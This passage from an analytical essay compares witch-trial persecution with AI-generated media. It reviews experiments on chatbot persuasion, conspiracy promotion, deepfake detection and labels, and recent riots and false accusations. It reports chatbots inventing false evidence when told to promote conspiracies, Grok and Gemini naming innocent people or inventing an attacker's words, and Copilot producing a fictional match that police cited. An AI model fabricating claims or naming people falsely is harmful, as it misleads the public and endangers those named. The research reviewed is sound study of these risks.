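The finding about earlier hostility cannot explain why Hohenberg executed so many more witches than Württemberg, because popular hostility to witches existed in almost every German village. Differences between their courts might explain it, but none of these modern studies compares places that had the same medium and the same hatred but different courts. In Rwanda and Nazi Germany the state wanted the violence, while in Russia and present-day Germany hate crimes were illegal and were committed by individuals and small groups.

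## Experiments on whether synthetic media changes beliefs

The studies of radio and social media measured real violence, but the researchers could not choose who heard what. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, so any later difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. Because they can't let anyone get hurt, most of these experiments measure what people say they believe, and a few measure small actions such as signing a petition. The VKontakte study showed that beliefs are an imperfect guide to violence.

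### Propaganda written by GPT-3

An early test used GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from a huge body of text to produce more of it) that OpenAI released in 2020. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real covert propaganda from Iran and Russia. About 8,200 adults took part, according to Inquirer's *AI propaganda as effective as the real thing*, a news report on the study. Among people who read no article, 24.4% believed the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore increased belief by about 83% as much as the real ones did.

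These people read the articles because researchers had asked them to, so the figures probably overstate the effect the same text would have on somebody scrolling past it. The comparison between GPT-3's articles and those by human propagandists is more reliable. GPT-3's were slightly less persuasive, but it could write far more of them. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of a Russian-backed website that adopted AI tools. The site published much more, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive than before. Like the printing press, AI lowered the cost of each additional item without making it more convincing.

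### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can answer the reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about nine points compared with no persuasion. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

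The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what mattered.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing, from 12 or more possible replies, the one that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence instead of just being persuasive | 2.3 |
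| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to each person, which many people fear AI will do, made very little difference to how persuasive they were. The number of checkable claims mattered much more. Persuasive training also worked on a small open model, which became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need access to the strongest models.

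The gain in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. A model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong, but the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing.

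Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set leading AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then.

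The participants could not screen out inaccurate claims. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Readers of the *Malleus* had a similar problem, since a busy judge could hardly check all of Kramer's sources.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign could, however, renew the effect with repeated conversations.

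### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The elaborated theory of witchcraft was a conspiracy theory about a hidden sect, so experiments on conspiracy beliefs are especially relevant. In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues published a method for reducing such beliefs. A participant names a conspiracy theory, gives the evidence for it and rates how likely it is to be true. An AI then argues against that evidence, and the participant rates the theory again.

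The second rating might have been lower anyway, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one later. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests for this with a control group that talks to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. It also tests whether a single written message works as well as a conversation. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report that relevant facts and evidence contributed most to the effect in experiments that varied the method.

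Rumours spread fastest just after a shocking event, when facts are scarce, so Costello and Rabb's team ran the experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about seven points out of 100 in both cases, and by about six points more than a list of the known facts did. Because there was little evidence on the Trump shooting, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions. The Kirk conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low in every group.

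The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, complied with almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory and raised belief by 11.9 points. Large changes were more common when the AI without safeguards argued against a theory. In that case 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

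Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points and left the effect of debunking at about 11. Some of the remaining effect of promotion came from true statements that the AI selected to give a false impression, which fact-checkers would find hard to flag.

Four newer models behaved very differently from one another when the researchers gave them permission to invent evidence.

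| Model told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this use. Among the other three, the model that lied least persuaded most. These models differ in too many ways for this to prove anything about lying, but the result fits the earlier finding that false claims by themselves don't increase persuasion.

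People were much less willing to pass on what they had come to believe. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by only about nine points in each case, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about posting something that might be false because it could damage their reputation.

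Corrections also worked. After hearing the case for a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation in which the AI exposed the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came within minutes and answered each false claim, whereas the targets of a real rumour can rarely reply to everyone who has heard it.

These results apply to persecution only up to a point. Some of the theories participants chose, such as the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, accuse a government, and convincing people that officials are hiding something differs from convincing them that the family next door is part of a plot. The sample also left out committed believers, who are probably more likely to act on their beliefs.

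### Can people still recognise a fake?

A deepfake is a recording in which software makes somebody appear to do or say something they did not. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent five-second clips of a person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Seven recent video generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, made the fakes. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and correctly recognised 76% of the real clips. Viewers had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the deepfakes in two other collections, which mainly showed talking faces. Detection software did no better than people, and several of the nine programs did about as well as guessing.

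Shykula and colleagues describe the human result as close to chance, which is a little too pessimistic. Someone who simply guessed "real" 76% of the time would have caught only 24% of the fakes. If half the clips were fake, these viewers would be right about 64% of the time. *Sure Enough to Share* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar accuracy, 62.5%, among 973 American adults who judged everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People can still do slightly better than guessing, but not well enough to be relied on.

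Training helps only a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged a set of deepfakes, learned which answers were wrong and judged again. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, but their confidence remained about 12 points too high. People in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) were equally confident about real and fake videos, although they were worse at judging the fakes. Still images are at least as hard to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine earlier experiments on faces, concludes that untrained people tend to do about as well as chance on high-quality fakes.

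Overconfidence could help fakes spread. In Xue and Qian's experiment, people who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to send the videos to friends or family. This is a correlation, and confident people might share more of everything. Most participants were reluctant to share any given clip, with average willingness at 2.4 on a seven-point scale.

Poor detection also leads people to doubt genuine recordings. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 clips in a feed are synthetic, and that viewers judge the clips as they did in the DF26 test. They would catch 53 of the fakes but wrongly reject 2,376 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about 2% of the clips they called fake would be fake. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people asked to look for fakes in a study, so they should raise fewer false alarms. But most of the clips they called fake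 would still be real unless fakes became much more common.

### Fabricated confessions and warning labels

The experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) most closely resemble a false accusation. In one, 275 Americans read about a fictional local official, and most then watched a secretly filmed video in which he admitted taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others a deepfake version. Before watching, some received a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows how many judged the official guilty because of the video.

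| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a control group that saw the video with the incriminating words drowned out. Without a warning, the fake was about as convincing as the real video. The specific warning roughly halved the fake's effect, but even people who said they knew the video was fake often relied on it. A third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten a burger. The fake convinced 87.5% of viewers without a warning and 56% with one.

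The groups were small, with 34 to 60 people each. The story was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the deepfake as part of the plot, as a film audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out. A labelled video could therefore have less effect on judgments about a real neighbour.

Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is a problem for laws that depend on disclosure, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires people who publish a deepfake to say that it is artificial.

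The general warning also made people less sure of the official's guilt when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to call the video fake. A guilty person could exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. It had not yet appeared in proceedings over mass atrocities, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, an account written around 2025 of a research project.

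Whether video persuades more than text is less clear. *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a review of the research, includes two studies in which people found the same false message more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text. But PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment in which home-made deepfakes were not clearly better than plain text. Depending on the story, 76% to 78% of participants recognised the fakes, but 33% also rejected a true story. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which politicians' reputations suffered even among viewers who realised that the video was false.

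### Hostility to minorities

Most experiments on how AI affects hostility try to reduce it. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation in Britain and Kenya. The most effective, a role-play that put the participant in a first-person story, raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points in Britain and 12.6 in Kenya, compared with a chat about daily life. Correcting false beliefs about refugees had no clear effect in Britain but raised support by 6.9 points in Kenya. In a separate British test two weeks after the conversation, the effect was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual level.

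People became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations changed how they perceived refugees, including how threatening refugees seemed. If the reverse is also possible, a chatbot could make people more willing to harm a group without making them dislike it more, and a survey of attitudes would miss the change.

Other researchers have also worked on reducing hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used an AI that played a supporter of the rival party. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested chatbots that argued in favour of immigrants. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries* (2026) used a chatbot that stressed either a shared identity with Latin American immigrants or a separate one. Stressing a separate identity comes closest to encouraging division, but this is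 much milder than telling people that a group is dangerous.

There are good ethical reasons not to run that test. The closest experiment in subject matter is probably *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which divided 616 people among four groups and had some of them speak aloud with an AI that insisted feminism had gone too far. Its subject was a political movement, though, not an accusation against particular people. The conspiracy experiments suggest that AI can push people toward or away from a belief, but hatred of a minority may not change in the same way, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

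### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that are useful because they measured what people did. The researchers asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI, either about a real petition on a topic such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, or about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed, with their real name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

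The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructions to use facts were among the best for changing attitudes and among the worst for getting people to sign. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. So an AI can mobilise people who already agree with it, and studies that measure only opinions will miss this. However, signing a petition is legal and takes little effort, and persuading a supporter to sign is far easier than persuading a man who dislikes refugees to attack their hostel.

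An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whose views shift. Suppose that hostility to a minority follows a bell curve in a region of one million people, and that only the 100 people (one in 10,000) above a very high threshold attack anyone.

| Who becomes more hostile | Average shift, in standard deviations | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody, by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 | 148 |
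| Everybody except the most hostile 1%, by 0.1 | 0.099 | 100 |
| Only the most hostile 1%, by 0.5 | 0.005 | 643 |

In the second and third rows, the average shifts are almost identical, but one produces 48 more attackers and the other produces none. In the last row, the average barely moves, but the number of attackers rises more than sixfold. A small average effect could therefore mean no extra violence or a great deal of it. To detect a shift of 0.005 standard deviations reliably, an experiment would need more than 600,000 people in each group, about eight times as many as Hackenburg and Tappin's team recruited in total. Researchers can learn more by recruiting people who are already hostile, but that raises ethical problems.

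The example leaves out much of what turns hostility into violence. A person above the threshold may not act because they have no companions, no opportunity or a strong fear of the police.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Researchers paid the participants for their attention. In the contest with expert debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to argue with a political chatbot for that long. If a conversation moves opinions by ten points but only one person in a hundred has it, the population average moves by a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so they could encounter persuasion in conversations they began for other reasons.

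Most of the experiments also test a single exposure, whereas a rumour in a real feed may return every day from different people. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reports a month-long field study of 434 women with low literacy in Indian slums, in which an AI-generated presenter corrected false beliefs about health. It suggests that synthetic video can have a lasting effect on people who read little, an audience that printers once reached through songs and woodcuts. But it tested accurate health information, and the effects of accusations may last for a longer or shorter time.

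Participants also answer alone, without seeing a neighbour start an attack or hearing that the next town has already made arrests. In the study of 553 cities, nearby trials predicted a city's first trial much better than new books did. If people act mainly because others have acted, a fake video that persuades a few of them could have a much larger effect than an experiment would predict, or no effect if everyone waits for someone else to start.

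The samples consist mostly of ordinary adults who take online surveys. In the witch trials, a few judges and princes decided whether an accusation led to an execution, and in Rwanda local leaders recruited many of the killers. Clark and Lewandowsky's method could be adapted to people with that kind of power by giving serving police officers or magistrates the same case file, with or without a fabricated confession, and asking whether they would order an arrest. None of the experiments described here did this.

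## Synthetic media in recent riots, hate campaigns and false accusations

In recent years synthetic media has appeared in riots, in campaigns against Muslims and in false accusations against named people. None of these cases has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much harm would have happened without synthetic media. Evidence of what was synthetic, who made it and what conflict came first is still sometimes enough to rule out an explanation.

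### The invented name at Southport

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance party in Southport, in north-west England. Suspects under 18 are anonymous under British law, so the police did not name him. According to *From rumours to riots* (2024), an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, one X user appears to have been the first to give the attacker the false name "Ali al-Shakati". The user also claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on a watch list at MI6, which does not handle terrorism inside Britain.

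A small website called Channel3 Now published the false name in an article, which much larger accounts then cited. By 3 p.m. the next day, more than 18,000 accounts had mentioned the name over 30,000 times on X alone. X listed it as a trending topic, and TikTok was still suggesting it as a search about nine hours after the police had said it was false. That evening rioters attacked Southport's mosque, and more than 50 police officers were injured. Riots followed elsewhere in England and in Northern Ireland.

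The police had said the name was false at about midday, hours before the first riot. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to identify the suspect, who was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The worst weekend of violence followed. Many rioters must have either missed the correction or no longer needed the false story. The false name probably helped start the riots, but it does not explain well why they continued.

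*Riot Starter*, an article by Stockwell (2026), a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, describes AI-generated songs that urged people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. AI images also showed white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. This material accompanied the accusation but did not create it, since the songs and pictures made sense only to people who already blamed Muslims for the killings.

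Stockwell thinks AI was involved earlier, because he names Channel3 Now as the original publisher of the false information. Its owners had set up the site through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income, and the site seems to have had little human editing. But according to ISD, the site repeated what an X user had already posted. If ISD is right, a person made up the name and the site's software at most helped to spread it, which anyone could have done by hand in seconds.

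Logically Facts (2024) reports that Channel3 Now exploited anti-immigrant talk that was already circulating, and the four most widely shared posts with the name came from accounts that regularly attacked Muslims and migrants. Some newspapers blamed Russia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) replied that very little was known about any Russian role, and that blaming outside agitators obscured a more troubling reality. A short written claim was enough to spread the accusation, as it was with the letters about well-poisoning in 1348.

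### Southampton and Belfast, 2026

AI played a larger part in the British unrest of June 2026, which followed two unrelated stabbings. In Southampton, a court had sentenced a man for murdering Henry Nowak the previous December, and police body-camera footage showed officers handcuffing Nowak as he lay dying. In Belfast, video of a man being stabbed in the street had spread online. *From posts to protests* (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), another ISD analysis, describes how activists used both crimes as arguments against migrants in general.

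When internet users wanted to know who the officers in the Southampton footage were, Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly identified one as a woman who had left the force more than a year before the murder. She told the BBC that she had received threats of violence and had to go into hiding. The judges in Bamberg also got names by questioning people who did not know the answer. Junius invented names to stop the torture, and a chatbot may produce one simply because its developers trained it to be helpful, but both put the people they name in danger.

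Somebody also altered a still from the footage so that an officer's fingernails looked like claws. Far-right politicians and influencers in Britain and the United States shared the image, and some wrote of "demonic hands". In Belfast, organisers used AI to make posters for protests that turned into riots. One far-right group published screenshots that apparently showed it asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, what the attacker was shouting in the video. The sound was very poor, but Gemini gave a definite answer, and the group presented it as evidence for action against the city's Muslims.

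O'Connor and colleagues call generative AI a "core component" of far-right mobilisation. They show that activists used it readily, but they don't count AI posts or estimate how many people saw them. They do count posts calling for "remigration", a far-right term for deporting non-white people. These rose from about 58,000 in the whole of May to 87,000 in the first two weeks of June. One of the first posts about the Belfast attack, by the activist Tommy Robinson, had seven million views on X, so a report of a real crime could spread widely without any forgery.

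A volunteer with ordinary software could have made similar posters, so the riots are unlikely to have depended on them. The former officer, however, would probably have been left alone if Grok had not named her, although internet users have also misidentified people without AI.

### Other attacks and emergencies

Stockwell counts at least 14 other crises since Southport in which AI added to confusion, conspiracy theories or harm. The table lists the cases he describes in most detail.

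| Event | What was false or synthetic | Who spread it | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India–Pakistan conflict, 2025 | Grok took old footage of a Sudanese airport for an Indian missile strike | X's own chatbot | Risk of confusion during fighting |
| Car driven into crowds at Liverpool's football parade, 2025 | Fake accounts, which posted 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker | Account owners apparently seeking advertising money | More speculation |
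| Israel–Iran conflict, 2025 | Videos of missile strikes on cities | Both sides | Possible confusion among civilians looking for safety |
| Shooting of Charlie Kirk, 2025 | "Sharpened" pictures of the suspect with a different face and shirt; a false identification by Grok | Amateur detectives; X's own chatbot | Grok named an innocent person as the killer |
| Bondi Beach attack, 2025 | An image of a survivor who seemed to be faking his injuries | Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network | More than ten million views |

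Of these cases, the Bondi image is the closest to the literature of persecution, because it turned a victim into supposed proof that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack. It reached a very large audience, but nobody has shown that a viewer attacked anyone because of it.

Stockwell's institute published a longer study of such crises in February 2026. Its researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulation (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Those are sensible ways to find out how people misuse a tool, but they can't measure how much violence the misuse caused.

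In France, protests and riots in October 2026 drew foreign propagandists within days. Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026) attributes much of the amplification to actors linked to Russia and Iran. On 19 October, one Russian operation released ten false stories, each presented as the work of a different news organisation. David Colon, who wrote the preface, stresses that the protests were French in origin, and that the Kremlin did much the same during the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, before today's generative tools.

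None of these cases involves sorcery, the accusation closest to those in the early modern trials. People in some countries still kill neighbours they suspect of witchcraft, and villagers in Papua New Guinea nearly did so in 2015, when a measles epidemic was enough to prompt the accusation. But the organisations that track AI fakes concentrate on elections, wars, immigration and terrorism, so their records are not a good guide to whether anyone has used a cloned voice or a fake picture to accuse a supposed witch.

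### AI images of Muslims in India

Campaigns against Muslims in India have produced a longer record, because hostile images appear there all the time and not only after an attack. The main study is *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington. The centre examined 297 Hindu nationalist accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook between May 2023 and May 2025 and found 1,326 harmful AI-generated posts about Muslims. Few appeared in 2023 and many more from the middle of 2024, as the tools became popular.

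Sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most interactions, more than 6.7 million, according to Al Jazeera. MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, reports that platforms removed only one of the 187 posts that researchers flagged as breaking the rules.

The researchers chose accounts with a history of targeting religious minorities. This was a reasonable way to find the material, but it means the study can't show whether AI images made anyone newly hostile. The 1,326 posts average about four and a half per account over two years, so AI images were probably a small part of what most of these accounts published. Interactions can include angry replies, so they don't measure how many people were persuaded.

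Fake sexual images and videos harm the women they depict, even if every viewer knows they are fake. Campaigners in the witch trials sold woodcuts of naked women at the sabbath, but those women were imaginary or looked like nobody in particular, whereas AI tools can put a real neighbour's face in the picture.

Political parties have used AI images of Muslims too. In September 2025 the Assam branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs both India and that state, posted an AI-generated video of Muslims taking over public places, which it presented as Assam's future without the party. The video was hardly meant to pass for real footage. Who posted it matters more, because a party in government controls police and prosecutors, and people who already want to attack a minority may conclude that nobody will stop them, as people in Rwanda could in 1994. The problem is not limited to India.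 CETaS, Stockwell's centre at the Turing Institute, found that some parties made the misuse of AI worse in elections during 2025.

Nobody has linked the images to a rise in attacks. India Hate Lab's *Hate Speech Events in India 2025* (2026) records 1,318 hate speech incidents, up 13% from 1,165 in 2024, but these are cases of speech, not violence. Inflammatory speeches have become a normal campaign tactic in India, which could explain the increase without AI. A better test would be whether attacks rose more in districts where the images circulated widely, after controlling for earlier violence and which party ran the state.

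### A forged recording at a Maryland school

The clearest case of a fake leading to harm comes from Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. On 17 January 2024, a recording spread on social media in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. An Instagram account with 261,000 followers posted it. Segelbaum and Griffin's (2025) Baltimore Banner article, *‘Life will never be the same’*, recounts the case based on the court hearing.

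The school system immediately removed Eiswert as principal. Callers flooded the school's front desk, and staff told the authorities they felt unsafe. Eiswert, who had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, received threats, including one that the world would be better with him dead.

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he had never made the remarks and that he suspected AI. He also named the person he thought responsible, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. The two had been discussing whether the school would renew Darien's contract, given his poor performance. Police then built the case from several kinds of evidence:

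- They tied Darien to the Gmail account that had sent the clip to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media.
- Catalin Grigoras, who directs a centre for media forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content in the audio. He also found that somebody had edited it and added background noise to make it more realistic.
- After nine months, police managed to open Darien's phone. He had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023.

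Most of this evidence, including the email account and the subscription, came from outside the recording, so even a careful listener could not have found it. Police arrested Darien in April 2024, about three months after the clip appeared. Eiswert was under suspicion for those months, even though he had identified the likely culprit within a day.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. He received four months in jail for disturbing school operations. Newsday reports that the original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The judge said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently. By then Eiswert was principal of a middle school and suing the school system.

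Earlier hostility explains less here than at Southport. Darien had a grudge, but the people who threatened Eiswert had no known quarrel with him before they heard the clip. They knew that racism in schools was real, which made the story believable. If Darien had written the same words in an anonymous letter, the school would probably have investigated before removing anyone. So for this one man the fake was close to being a driver. It was a false accusation and not a persecution, because nobody then pursued other people for the same offence.

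### Officials who acted on synthetic evidence

The *Malleus* could do harm when a judge believed it, so a close modern parallel would be a police force or court that punished people because of AI-generated fabrications. The Maryland school system is one example, although it was an employer and not a court. The police there instead checked whether the recording was real.

In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's November football match against Aston Villa. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, records that West Midlands Police justified the ban with inaccurate intelligence, which referred to a match that had never taken place. The error reportedly came from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the chief constable later acknowledged it.

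An official consulted a tool, the tool produced a plausible sentence, and colleagues treated it as intelligence. The case is a more worrying precedent because nobody forged anything. The invented match was only one item in a larger file, so the ban might have gone ahead without it, and the penalty was slight compared with arrest. But the same kind of mistake made witch trials so dangerous. Officials accepted a written claim that nobody had checked, and a group of people lost something as a result. The Spanish rules of 1614 required inquisitors to look for outside evidence before an arrest, and following them would have exposed the error.

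Courts have caught some fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in California, the judge threw out the lawsuit in September 2025 after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. Courts have advantages over a school board under pressure the morning after a scandal, such as more time and an opposing side with a reason to look for forgeries. A fake would be harder to catch if the defendant could not afford an expert.

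### What the counts measure

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checking organisations, has the longest series of figures on AI-generated falsehoods. Its members began counting fact-checks of such falsehoods in March 2023, when they made up 5% of the total, according to EDMO's Central European branch, CEDMO (2023). EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) puts the share at 16% in December 2025, then a record. It was about 20% in January 2026 and 17% in February (EDMO, 2026), and about 11% in May. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports 15% for June, and its *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports the same share for September, the latest figure.

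The share has roughly tripled since 2023 but has not grown steadily during 2026. It is a share of the articles that fact-checkers chose to write, not of all falsehoods in circulation. Dividing the totals by the number of contributing organisations shows how much this matters.

| Month | Organisations | Fact-checks | Fact-checks per organisation | AI fact-checks per organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
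| March 2023 | 23 | 1,006 | 43.7 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 42.5 | 6.6 |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 43.6 | 6.7 |

Each organisation publishes about 43 articles a month, whatever is happening online, presumably because that is what its staff can manage. The figures can therefore show that AI fakes have replaced other falsehoods among the claims fact-checkers cover, but not whether the total amount of misinformation has risen or fallen. They also probably miss most text written by language models, which rarely has a visible flaw like the extra fingers in some AI images.

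Many of the AI fakes have little to do with hatred. EDMO attributes the rise in June mainly to AI videos of World Cup fans, many of them sexualised. In September, people shared false videos of floods in Nepal and a volcano in Indonesia, probably for money. Other fakes did target minorities, including one that showed a crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport.

August 2026 is a rough test of whether AI drives surges of hostile rumour. A migration crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, pushed falsehoods about immigration up to about 22% of all fact-checks, but the share involving AI fell that month. EDMO's list of the most widespread stories also includes misleading uses of real material. The surge evidently did not require more AI than usual, though one month proves little, and the AI share may have fallen only because the total included so many other stories about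 Ceuta.

AI fakes have become common by other counts too. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa collected 1,294 fact-checks of AI falsehoods in at least ten languages, and Agência Brasil (2026) reports that the yearly number rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the charity's staff suspected AI in four of their fact-checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, but warns that this is not a rigorous count. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that the EU's diplomatic service found AI in 27% of the 540 foreign manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025.

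Election fakes were rarer than many people had predicted. Researchers at the Turing Institute found only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election, and no evidence that they meaningfully changed the result (Carter, *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*). These findings are more than two years old, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

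### Does supply or demand limit misinformation?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown. Their main point was that false stories were already plentiful and nearly free, so anyone who wanted them could find more than they had time to read. A small minority, often people who distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan, saw most of them. If demand limits how many false stories people read, adding more makes little difference.

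Suppose a man who dislikes migrants looks at 100 hostile posts a day. If AI makes 15 of them, he still looks at 100. The AI posts make him more likely to attack someone only if they are more inflammatory than the 15 they replaced, or if they make him look for longer.

Simon, Altay and Mercier made similar arguments about quality and targeting. They argued that forgers had photo-editing software for decades but mostly did not use it, because an old picture with a false caption works well enough. They also argued that generative AI does not ensure that a personalised message reaches the right person.

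Southport fits this account well, since an invented name in plain text had more effect than any AI picture. The EDMO series fits too, since 85% of its fact-checks still concern falsehoods with no known use of AI. People who disagree usually cite cheap personal targeting, networks of AI personas and better video.

The first of these replies is weak if it means matching the message to the reader, which added only 0.4 points to persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It is much stronger if it means matching the fake to the victim. No real recording existed of the Maryland high school principal insulting his students, so before voice cloning Darien would have needed a good mimic. For accusations against a particular person, the supply of convincing fakes really was the limit, and AI has removed it. This matters for the comparison with the witch trials because a court needed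 a named neighbour to try and something that looked like proof.

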